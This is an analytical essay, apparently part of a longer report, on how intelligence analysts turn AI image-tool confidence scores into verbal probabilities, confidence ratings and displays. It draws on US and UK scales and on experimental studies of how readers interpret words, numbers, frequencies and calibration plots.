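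### Converting a score into words

The same model score can correspond to different words on the US and UK scales, and the UK scale has no word for some scores. The conversions below treat each score as a real probability.

| Score | US term | UK term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Very unlikely | None (between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely") |
| 0.42 | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| 0.50 | Roughly even chance | None (between "realistic possibility" and "likely") |
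| 0.77 | Likely | None (between "likely" and "highly likely") |
| 0.87 | Very likely | Highly likely |
| 0.93 | Very likely | None (between "highly likely" and "almost certain") |

The gaps in the UK scale do little harm to human judgements, because an analyst who thinks in steps of five percentage points has a term for every value from 5% to 95% except 50%. But a tool that reports two decimal places can give 99 scores between 0 and 1, and 25 of them fall in a gap. Since the UK ranges are approximate, an analyst could round 0.93 up to 95% and write "almost certain". A more cautious colleague might write "highly likely", and PHIA's guidance gives no rounding rule. The US ranges instead share endpoints, so a score of 0.80 is both "likely" and "very likely".

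The two words for 0.42 also differ in emphasis. "Unlikely" draws attention to the reasons why the vehicle may not be a launcher, and "realistic possibility" to the reasons why it may be. Kent recognised this problem in his own chart. He wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" sounds much more negative than the writer intends. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was said to have "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was said to be "quite uncertain", although a control group had assigned the two phrases the same probabilities. A British and an American officer with the same score of 0.42 might therefore disagree about whether to order another satellite pass.

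Converting a score into a word also discards information that an all-source analyst could use. Suppose the launcher scores 0.42 and the service then intercepts the call from the earlier example, which multiplies the odds by 9. An analyst who knows the score can start from odds of 42 to 58 and get a probability of 87%. An analyst who has only the American "unlikely" must start from a range of 20% to 45% and will end up with a range of 69% to 88%. In practice, few people would do this calculation with words. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) cites research in which analysts resorted to guessing when they had to combine verbal probabilities, and became less accurate.

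### False precision

According to PHIA, UK assessments express probability in words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% could make them look more precise than they are. This worry is reasonable for judgements about, say, a foreign leader's intentions. An analyst who puts the chance of an invasion at 55% probably could not explain why it is not 52% or 60%.

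That reason does not apply to a model's score, which is calculated before anyone decides how to present it. But a calculated number can still be falsely precise. If a tool's scores are off by seven percentage points on average, the second decimal place in 0.93 means very little. Where launchers are rare, a score of 0.9 may mean a probability of only about 8%, as in the earlier example.

Putting the score into words would not help with either problem. On the UK scale, "highly likely" would be at least four steps too high for that 8%, and the reader would no longer have a number to question. It would be better to correct the score for the base rate, then round it or give a range so that it is no more precise than the tool's test results can support.

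PHIA's reason still applies to the sentence the minister reads, because nobody has measured most of what that judgement depends on, such as the other side's plans. It may be best to keep the number with the detection and use a word for the overall judgement. In the US, the number could go in the description of the quality of sources and methods that ICD 203 already requires analysts to give. However, readers may give the only number on the page more weight than the words around it.

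### Whether readers know what the words mean

A scale helps only if readers take the words as the writer meant them. Wintle and colleagues tested this for four ICD 203 terms with 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from published US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to four formats. One group saw only the words, while a second could click on a link to a table of the official ranges. A third could see the range by moving the mouse over the word, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

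The main measure was the overlap between each participant's range and the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021) argued in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that this measure was too harsh. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, because that range covers 60% of the official 55–80%, even though it lies entirely within it. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data using the share of each participant's range that fell inside the official one.

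| Format | Overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Overlap (Mandel and Irwin) | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Brackets did best on every measure. The link helped little, mainly because people rarely used it. Only 47% of those who had it ever clicked, and on average they did so for two of the eight sentences. Busy ministers seem unlikely to look up a table more often than volunteers in an experiment.

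Participants who saw a numeric range in brackets beside the probability word could do well by copying it, yet 18% of their best estimates fell outside that range. The experiment shows that people read numbers placed beside a word, but not that they make better decisions as a result.

Services could instead change the scale to match what people already think the words mean. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10, could stand in for phrases such as "likely". They averaged the answers and drew the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the point where one began to fit better than the other. They tested this scale on 27 UK analysts. On average, 79% of the UK analysts' readings fell within its ranges, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the scale that UK Defence Intelligence used at the time. A simpler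 method, which used only the probability each analyst thought fitted a phrase best, captured 58%.

The groups were small, and the measure favours scales with wide ranges. A scale with one word for everything from 0% to 100% would score perfectly. The analysts also used words loosely at the extremes. The UK group's best match for "remote chance" averaged 17%, far above 5%, the top of the lowest range on both current scales. A scale built on this usage would have no word for a 2% chance of a very harmful event, which may be the most important thing a service has to report. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for such extremes, even if readers have to learn them.

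PHIA says that academic research informed the Yardstick's terms and ranges, which follow an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Dhami and colleagues tested how military readers interpret the terms by showing 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart that linked 12 people to a central point. The links were labelled with the Yardstick's terms, plus the American "roughly even chance", and participants estimated the probability that each person belonged to an insurgent group. Their estimates did not fully comply with the official scales and varied considerably between participants, who sometimes gave different numbers when the same term appeared twice. The participants were not native English speakers, so the result is better evidence about sharing assessments with allies than about British readers.

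### How numbers affect decisions and estimates

Numbers could be clearer than words and still do harm if they made officials more confident than the evidence justifies. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials. Most were US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from intelligence and other agencies. The researchers also surveyed 3,017 people online.

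Participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free three American hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a particular compound and that, if they were there, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the raid on a seven-point scale was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Numbers made these officials more cautious, though critics of numbers had feared the opposite.

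The effect was much weaker across the full set of scenarios, which included a drone strike and aid to local forces. Among the other 208 officials, average support was only 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger online sample showed a clear drop of 0.45 points. The evidence that numbers did not encourage risky action is stronger than the evidence that they reliably discourage it.

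Friedman and colleagues do not establish why numbers reduced support. One possible reason is that readers can multiply them. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of getting them out if they are give a 52% chance of success, which sounds much worse than "likely" and "very likely."

Numbers worked less well when people had to produce them. The researchers asked participants 30 factual questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five about the future. Some answered in percentages and others with one of seven probability words, which the researchers converted into numbers for scoring. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the word group.

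Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The gap shrank to 8% when the researchers converted the words to numbers using the ICD 203 ranges, and to 6% when they used the meanings people usually give them. Among participants who scored better than the median, there was no significant difference between words and percentages. Friedman and colleagues suspect that professional analysts would be less affected, and cite earlier research in which an hour of training markedly reduced overconfidence.

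An officer who reads an AI tool's score is like the officials who read about the raid, and the experiment gives no reason to hide the number from that officer. A specialist who looks at the photograph and replaces the tool's 0.87 with a personal estimate is more like the people who answered the factual questions, so the specialist's percentage may well be too extreme.

### The case for words and the case for numbers

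Many officials have firmly opposed expressing likelihood in numbers. Friedman and colleagues note that in 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages for this purpose. The usual objection is false precision, and the standard reply is that an analyst can give a range. "55% to 75%" is no more exact than the UK's "likely" but leaves less room for misunderstanding. The official scales already attach numbers to words, so an analyst who writes "likely" is committed to a range anyway.

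Analysts may also dislike numbers because other people can check them. Dhami reports that Canadian analysts worried that managers would use numerical estimates to score their performance. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes similar resistance to explicit statements of uncertainty among climate scientists, and occasionally among weather forecasters. This explains why writers prefer words, but not why readers should. Numbers would be worse for readers only if worried analysts hedged by moving every estimate towards 50%. The people who used percentages in Friedman and colleagues' survey moved their estimates away from 50%, but their careers weren't at stake. The objection doesn't apply to a model's score, which the developers should be checking against outcomes anyway.

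Dhami and Mandel make the fullest case for numbers in *Words or numbers?* (2021). They accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that readers with weak numeracy may misunderstand them. In their view, training and practice can reduce both problems, while words are inherently vague. Numbers also allow finer distinctions than a seven-step scale. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that political forecasters can use nine to 12 levels of probability accurately.

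Numbers are ambiguous too, as defenders of words can point out. Ho and colleagues note that readers may take a figure to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly" that value. But this ambiguity is easier to remove than the ambiguity of words, because the writer can add "about".

Readers seem to lean towards numbers. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 participants. The first included 41 intelligence analysts. Most of the non-experts preferred numbers, while the analysts were about evenly split, but most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative.

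Many participants also had trouble translating words into numbers consistently. When the researchers put other short tasks between the questions, about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-experts gave incoherent answers for "likely" and "unlikely", such as a best estimate outside their own lower and upper limits. The analysts' figures are rough because there were only 41 of them, but they suggest that even professionals may not have a stable number in mind when they read "likely".

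### Words and numbers together

A service can avoid much of this argument by printing both words and numbers. The longest trial took place in a Canadian intelligence unit between 2004 and 2011. According to Wintle and colleagues, the unit put a figure out of ten beside each probability word, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Barnes, who promoted the scheme, reports that analysts resisted at first because they thought the figures would look like scientific measurements. He says that they got used to the figures, which led people to give the judgements more attention. His account does not compare the unit with one that used only words.

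Ho and colleagues also recommend combining words with numbers, and suggest that the numerical range can be narrower than the word's official range when the evidence is good enough. An analyst might write "very likely (90–95%)". This would suit AI outputs well, including scores that fall in the gap in the UK scale. A specialist whose tool gives a well-tested score of 0.77 could write "likely (75–80%)".

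There is less evidence for putting a case-specific estimate in brackets beside a probability word than for brackets in general. Wintle and colleagues printed the official range beside each word and did not test case-specific estimates. They also had no group that saw only numbers, so their experiment cannot show whether the word adds anything to the number.

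## Two meanings of confidence

When analysts say they have "high confidence" in a judgement, they mean analytic confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgement. They can have high confidence that something is unlikely. A "confidence" of 0.87 from a well-calibrated image tool, by contrast, means that the tool's answer is very probably right. A minister may read the analysts' phrase in the same way and think that their judgement is very probably true.

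Readers can mistake one meaning for the other. Suppose the image tool labels any score above 0.85 "high", so the imagery specialist writes "launcher, high confidence" in a report. If an all-source analyst copies the phrase into an assessment, the minister will think the evidence is strong, although it may be a single photograph taken through cloud.

This kind of confusion predates AI. In 2002 a US intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, note that a reader could have taken this to mean a 90% chance, or a chance nearer 60% that most analysts agreed on. There was little discussion at the time of which meaning applied.

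### The UK rating

UK analysts give a judgement an Analytical Confidence Rating (AnCR) of High, Moderate or Low, separately from its term on the Probability Yardstick. According to PHIA, they choose the rating with an evaluation tool that covers three categories:

- Information Base: the information and sources behind the assessment
- Analytical Rigour: how the analysts examined that information
- Complexity and Volatility: how the subject itself affects the assessment, for example how fast the situation is changing

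For the launcher, the analyst would consider how many independent sources there are, whether anyone has seriously tested the idea that the vehicle is a fuel truck, and how often vehicles at the site come and go. PHIA's guidance describes the categories but not how the tool combines them into one rating.

The same "Low" can therefore have different causes. Another satellite pass may solve the problem of a single cloudy photograph, but if the launchers move every night, a new photograph will soon be out of date. PHIA requires each rating to come with a statement of the source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, how to increase confidence. For the launcher, the statement might read: "Confidence is low because we have one photograph, taken through cloud. A radar image would show the vehicle's shape."

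Some evidence supports including rigour in the rating. *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) examined assessments that analysts in the Netherlands Armed Forces wrote during their qualification training. More rigorous assessments tended to contain more successful predictions, but rigour was less strongly related to the precision of the stated probabilities than the researchers had expected.

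### US practice

In the US, ODNI's directive ICD 203 requires analysts to explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgement. Under the directive, this confidence may rest on the logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence.

A 2019 paper in a National Intelligence University series, which ODNI (2024) released under freedom of information law, attributes much of the trouble to this omission. Most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All gave the most weight to sourcing, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most products, which would make the rating nearly useless to readers.

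The paper also describes earlier attempts to separate the two ideas. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, then dropped the scheme. In 1984 a committee on weapons systems issued a table of likelihood terms and their numerical ranges, but called it a "Confidence Level Table." After complaints from senior readers, a 2013 instruction required writers of the President's Daily Brief to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. Since 2015, ICD 203 has prohibited combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence.

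This rule prevents phrases such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", but it does not define "high confidence" for readers. The paper found that the confusion continued, and discussed whether the agencies should improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. The Director of National Intelligence reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to the US Intelligence Community, but the confidence levels remain undefined.

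Isaksen and McNaught (2019), in *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, interviewed ten Norwegian military decision-makers, most of them generals or admirals, and eight intelligence analysts. The decision-makers commonly felt that analysts were not open about how they arrived at a confidence level.

Practitioners still disagree about what a confidence level should measure. In *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, Levin (2025) argues that it should rate the process, such as the time spent and the number of analysts involved, while the evidence should determine how certain the analyst is. But one of Levin's six proposed scales rates the information base, so evidence would still count towards both confidence and certainty. A process rating could also mislead, because an analyst who spends five minutes on a clear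 photograph of a launcher may have a better basis for judgment than a large team that spends a week on a blurred one.

### Four combinations

The table below shows four combinations of likelihood and analytic confidence. The judgement is always that there is a launcher at the border site.

| Likelihood | Analytic confidence | What the analyst has |
|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | High | Clear photographs from two passes, an intercepted call and a reliable human source, all pointing to a launcher |
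| Highly likely | Low | One photograph with a score of 0.87, and an assumption that launchers are as common at the site as in the tool's test set |
| Highly unlikely | High | The same score of 0.87, but later and clearer photographs that resemble a fuel truck, and a reliable source who says the launchers never left their depot |
| Highly unlikely | Low | No recent photograph, only the knowledge that about one in ten similar sites has a launcher |

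In the third case, the analyst is confident that the tool is wrong, so a high score can accompany a low likelihood and a high AnCR. The last case resembles an example in Friedman and Zeckhauser, in which a doctor tells a patient that a disease is very unlikely because few people have it. A doctor who had run many tests might give the same probability but would have a much better basis for it.

Not everyone accepts that any probability can be paired with any level of confidence. The National Intelligence University paper calls it "nonsensical" to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgement. Yet the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, gave President George W. Bush a similar assessment in 2007. Hayden had no doubt that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but he gave the judgement low confidence because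 the agency could not find the rest of the programme, such as a plant to extract plutonium from the fuel. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount from Hayden's memoir that Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and that he would not strike.

Whether such a statement makes sense depends on what confidence means. Suppose it means that new evidence is unlikely to change the estimate. An analyst who is 95% sure today should expect to be 95% sure tomorrow on average, or else should change the estimate now. The chance that new evidence will lower the estimate to 50% or less can therefore be at most 10%, because a higher chance would pull the average below 95% even if the estimate otherwise rose to 100%. So it would be inconsistent to say "almost certain" and also expect the estimate to fall that far. But if confidence means having evidence about the particular case, an analyst can consistently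 be nearly certain because of what a country has done before and admit to having little evidence of what it is doing now.

### What the score leaves out

Some facts that matter a great deal to analytic confidence have no effect on the tool's calculation of a score.

A confidence score doesn't show how much testing supports it. Suppose testers checked 15 of one tool's detections with scores near 0.87 and found 13 correct, while another team checked 1,500 such detections from a second tool and found 1,300 correct. Both tools display 0.87 and were right about 87% of the time, but a standard 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 62% to 96% for the first tool and from about 85% to 88% for the second.

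An analyst's confidence in a detection should also depend on how similar the test images are to the field images. Lehmann and colleagues found with simulated cloud that a tool's accuracy can fall much further than its scores. An analyst who knows that nobody has tested the tool on a certain sensor should have less confidence in any detection it makes in that sensor's images.

Analysts can easily overlook the age of a model's training data. ICD 203 lists the age and continued currency of information among the factors that affect a source's quality, and an analyst could apply the same standard to a model. If the newest training image is three years old and the country has since bought a fuel truck that looks like a launcher, the tool may label that truck a launcher with a score of 0.87.

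These facts can also affect the likelihood. If testers have found that scores of 0.87 from a particular sensor are right only 60% of the time, the analyst should use 60%. If nobody has tested the scores, the analyst should lower the analytic confidence, and perhaps the estimate too. UK researchers have proposed a single "statistical confidence" rating for AI-derived intelligence, but PHIA's guidance on AnCRs does not mention AI.

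### Three kinds of analytic confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that services should stop trying to fit analytic confidence onto one scale. They divide it into three:

- Reliability of available evidence is the extent to which the estimate depends on evidence about the case instead of the analyst's prior beliefs.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how widely informed people could differ about the right probability.
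- Responsiveness to new information is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further work, given the time and resources available. Less responsiveness means more confidence.

Analysts can in principle state all three numerically, using probabilities about probabilities. The range of reasonable opinion is the spread of estimates that an analyst thinks could be right on the present evidence, such as 70% to 95%. Responsiveness is the spread of estimates that the analyst expects they might hold after more work. Reliability is the difference between the analyst's present view and the view that someone with no prior beliefs would have reached from the same evidence.

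The three often go together, but the search for Osama bin Laden shows why they are worth separating. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that his experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. In autumn 2010 Obama had asked the agencies to collect more intelligence. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to find out who lived there, and waiting increased the risk that the occupants would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that only responsiveness had changed much in those months, and that this change decided the matter.

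In standard decision theory, responsiveness matters when a commander can wait, because an estimate that may still change gives the commander more reason to keep the option open. If the commander has to act immediately, the commander compares one probability with a threshold, and a well-supported 87% counts the same as a poorly supported 87%. Suppose instead that the commander can wait, and that an air strike requires a 95% chance that a launcher is present. If no further collection could change the 87%, the commander should give up the strike. If tomorrow's satellite pass will move the estimate to either 98% or 40%, the commander should wait, because there is about an 81% chance that it will rise to 98%.

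All the officers and analysts whom Isaksen and McNaught interviewed thought it important to know whether further collection and analysis could lead to a different decision.

Reliability and range of opinion matter for other reasons. Many people think it is wrong to harm someone without concrete evidence, however likely it is that the person is guilty, and a government will find it harder to defend a strike if its own analysts disagreed about it.

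### Whether readers can use the distinctions

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their scheme on 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington. Most were US military officers, 32% came from civilian agencies and 12% were foreign officers. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers randomly varied the stated probability by 15 percentage points, for example giving a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a compound. They also varied what they told participants about three things: whether the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether disagreement among them was minimal or significant, and whether more investigation could substantially change their assessment.

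Probability, disagreement and responsiveness each affected support for action. Reliable evidence had an effect just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it did affect other answers, such as whether the decision would be hard to defend in public. Responsiveness had its largest effect on willingness to delay, as the researchers had predicted. The table shows average agreement, on a seven-point scale, that decision-makers should gather more information first.

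| | Assessment could change | Assessment would not change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants wanted to wait when more work could change the assessment, whether or not the analysts agreed. If more work would not change it, they were more willing to act when the analysts agreed. This is mostly sensible, though waiting has drawbacks when more work will not settle the question.

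The second experiment tested whether untrained people could produce such ratings. The researchers gave 1,000 people recruited online ten political questions each, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. Participants estimated a probability and then rated their answer on each of the three dimensions. They gave the same rating on all three only 17% of the time, and the differences followed a pattern. For the Clinton question, they tended to report plenty of reliable evidence and little chance of changing their minds, but also that reasonable people could disagree. The results show that people can tell the dimensions apart, but not that their ratings were accurate, for example that people who expected to change their minds actually did.

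Neither experiment used the labels that appear in real assessments. Participants read or rated full statements about evidence, disagreement and possible change, and never had to work out what "moderate confidence" meant. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested the labels themselves. Participants read descriptions of three overseas military operations that contained analysts' judgements. They gave numerical estimates of what each judgement meant, and said whether they would approve or delay the operation. In the first two experiments, with 275 and 796 participants, Duke compared four formats:

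- probability and confidence phrases in the text of the report
- the same phrases with a table of the numerical range for each probability phrase
- the same phrases with a table whose ranges varied with the confidence level
- a probability phrase followed in the text by a range that varied with the confidence level

Duke expected the table with varying ranges to help readers understand what a confidence level implies. For example, "likely" might mean 60% to 75% at high confidence and 45% to 90% at low confidence (these figures are invented).

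Numerical ranges, whether in the text or in a table, helped people interpret the probability phrases but did not help with confidence levels. Participants failed to use the confidence level correctly when deciding how precise to make their own estimates or when making decisions about the operations.

Duke also tried telling participants where the analyst's uncertainty came from, in the second experiment and in a third with 510 people. In the third, this information made participants' approval of the operation track the confidence level more closely. This does not prove that they made better decisions, because an invented operation has no known right answer. But the result supports PHIA's practice of attaching a statement to each rating, and fits Friedman and Zeckhauser's finding that officials respond to plain descriptions of the basis for an estimate. A minister probably learns very little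 from "low confidence" alone, but would at least have a question to ask if the rating came with a reason, such as "the only evidence is an image tool that nobody has tested on this sensor."

### Noisy data and lack of knowledge

Machine learning has a distinction that looks much like the one between likelihood and analytic confidence. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A photograph so blurred that a launcher and a fuel truck look identical creates aleatoric uncertainty, which more training images of the same quality will not remove. A sharp photograph of a type of vehicle that was missing from the training set creates epistemic uncertainty.

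A single score does not distinguish between them. Developers often try to do so with an ensemble, which is a group of networks that they train separately for the same task. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which for a score p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit for a score of 0.5 and close to 0 for a score near 0 or 1. The total then splits into two parts:

entropy of the average score = average entropy of the networks' scores + disagreement

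Suppose four networks examine two vehicles. All four give the first vehicle a score of 0.5. The total uncertainty and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero and the method classifies all the uncertainty as noise. For the second vehicle, two networks give 0.99 and two give 0.01. The average score is again 0.5 and the total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but each network's entropy is only 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of disagreement. The method classifies most of this uncertainty as lack of knowledge.

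The first part could sometimes be reported as likelihood and the second as analytic confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that an analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because a rigorous study shows an even race, or because the analyst has not studied the race. The two vehicles differ in roughly the same way.

But researchers do not agree on what counts as lack of knowledge. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language models, describes a case much like the second vehicle, in which only two opposite explanations remain. Epistemic uncertainty in this case is at its highest if it means disagreement between the explanations, but low if it depends on how many are still possible.

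The boundary also depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, points out that developers can reduce supposedly irreducible noise by taking additional measurements. An infrared image might distinguish a launcher from a fuel truck that looks identical in an ordinary photograph. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to most people but partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state.

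A more serious problem for intelligence work is that the networks may all agree because they all lack the same information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this can happen. Suppose a neighbouring country's army either always or never uses a certain truck to carry missiles, and the two possibilities are equally likely. All the training images come from elsewhere and give no evidence about which is true. The uncertainty about the truck is 1 bit and would stay there after a million more images from the same places, but inspecting one of the neighbouring army's trucks would remove it.

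Young also shows that an ensemble's disagreement can shrink to zero while this uncertainty remains. In one experiment, the disagreement fell about a thousandfold although the true uncertainty had not changed. In another type of training, disagreement depended on the networks' random starting values. Agreement among networks is therefore poor evidence of a sound basis, much as five analysts who have read the same report are not five sources. An analyst should ask where any further data would come from, as well as how much there would be.

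Analytic confidence also covers much more than the model. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, notes that epistemic uncertainty in this field usually means uncertainty about the trained model's parameters. An AnCR also has to allow for volatility, which more training images may not reduce, for flaws in the analyst's reasoning, and for deception. Four networks might each give an inflatable decoy a launcher score of 0.99, leaving almost no uncertainty of either technical kind. An analyst who knows that the country uses inflatable decoys would still have good reason to give a Low rating.

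## Percentages, frequencies, calibration plots and confidence bands

The tool can show the specialist the launcher's score of 0.87 as a percentage, a frequency, a coloured light or a shaded box. Its developers may add a graph of how accurate such scores were in testing. Readers make different mistakes with each format.

### Percentages

A percentage takes up little space but leaves the reader to work out what it is a percentage of. A specialist could easily mistake "87%" for the tool's accuracy across all its boxes, or for a measure of how closely the vehicle resembles a launcher, when the figure describes only the boxes with that score.

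A number may also persuade people regardless of its value. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) cites a study in which people relied more on an AI system when they saw any figure for its accuracy, even when that figure was 50% on a choice between two answers, which is no better than guessing.

Percentages are more useful when the tool also displays the alternatives. If it shows only "Launcher 50%", the remaining 50% could be spread over many kinds of vehicle. If it shows "Launcher 50%, fuel truck 48%", the specialist knows to check whether the vehicle is a fuel truck.

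### Frequencies

A frequency statement specifies the group, as in "of 100 boxes with this score, 87 contain launchers". The reader doesn't have to guess what the number refers to and can more easily picture the 13 wrong boxes.

Cao and colleagues compared the two formats in an experiment with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Most were young and well educated. Each person looked at 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of which were cancers, and judged whether each was benign. They then saw an AI model's answer, which was right for 12 of the 15, and gave a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four displays:

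- no confidence information
- the model's raw score as a percentage, such as 82
- the score after calibration, such as 72
- the calibrated score as a frequency: "In 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign", of which 51 would actually be benign

The analysis focused on cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's. If people were using the scores, they should have switched to the model's answer more often when its score was high.

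| Display | Did switching rise with the model's raw score? | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | No (p = 0.62) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No (p = 0.97) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | No (p = 0.80) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

People's switching was related to the model's score only in the frequency format, and no format reduced over-reliance. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about a dozen people and about 20 relevant cases.

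The frequency format also had little chance to help, because paying attention to a confidence score reduces over-reliance only if wrong answers tend to have low scores. The model's wrong answers had raw scores of 0.94, 0.82 and 0.64, so a person who followed the scores closely would have been inclined to accept the first two. Before they saw the model's answer, 86% of participants had correctly identified the lesion that the model called benign with a score of 0.94.

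The frequency format also helped when the model agreed with a person's wrong answer. People with no confidence information became 13 points surer of themselves on a 100-point scale and those with the raw percentage became 10 points surer, while the frequency group became slightly less sure. The frequency group did not report understanding the model's confidence any better than the others did, so an intelligence service that only asked its analysts which display was clearest might miss this benefit.

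Part of the effect may come from the wording rather than the frequencies. The researchers calculated the second number by multiplying 100 by the score twice, so a score of 0.60 gives 36 and a score of 0.95 gives 90. This makes the gap between weak and strong answers look larger than it does in percentages. The wording is also odd if "samples like this" means images with the same score, because the model would label all 100 of them benign, and 72 would actually be benign. An intelligence service would do better to use the simpler sentence, but Cao and colleagues did not test it.

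### Coloured lights

Frequency statements take longer to read than percentages, and developers sometimes replace numbers with colours so that users can read the score at a glance. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared traffic-light colours with decimal scores. Their 104 participants, about half of them students, played customer service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. They matched each of ten emails to one of eight prepared replies, which an AI system had ranked. The participants knew that the system's first choice was right 80% of the time.

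On two emails the system's first choice was wrong and its second was right. Each format did better on one of them.

| | First choice (wrong) | Second choice (right) | Correct answers with decimals | Correct answers with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 6 | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Email 9 | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

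Markus and colleagues suggest that the colours explain the reversal. On email 6, the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the right reply. On email 9, both replies had yellow lights and so looked equally good, which meant people had to compare them, while the decimals still ranked the wrong reply higher.

This is plausible, but the emails also differed in difficulty. The researchers could not explain why the decimal group did better on one email where the system was right. The experiment also had no group that saw the ranking without uncertainty information, so it cannot show that either format helped.

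Colours hide differences within a band and exaggerate differences across its boundary. If an image tool turned green at 0.90, vehicles with scores of 0.89 and 0.91 would look like different kinds of detection, while 0.51 and 0.89 might both be yellow. Developers who choose the boundaries are setting thresholds that the specialist may not know.

### Calibration plots

Percentages, frequencies and lights accompany individual outputs. A calibration plot instead summarises how a tool's scores performed on a whole test set, with the score on the horizontal axis and the fraction of correct outputs on the vertical axis. The 1,000 launcher detections tabulated earlier give three points:

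| Score (across) | Fraction correct (up) | Detections behind the point | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 200 | Below the diagonal |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 300 | On the diagonal |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 500 | Below the diagonal |

The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks where the score equals the fraction correct. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Only the distance from the diagonal matters for calibration, though a reader used to ordinary graphs might look for high points. The point at 0.9 is the highest of the three, but the scores there are ten percentage points too high.

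To interpret a new score, the reader finds it on the horizontal axis, goes up to the line joining the points and reads across to the vertical axis. A score of 0.87 lies between the second and third points, where the line is at about 0.785. The specialist should therefore treat a score of 87% from this tool as just under 79%, provided the photograph is like those in the test.

This correction is an average over a group of detections. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a well-calibrated model may give the same score to an easy case and a hard one.

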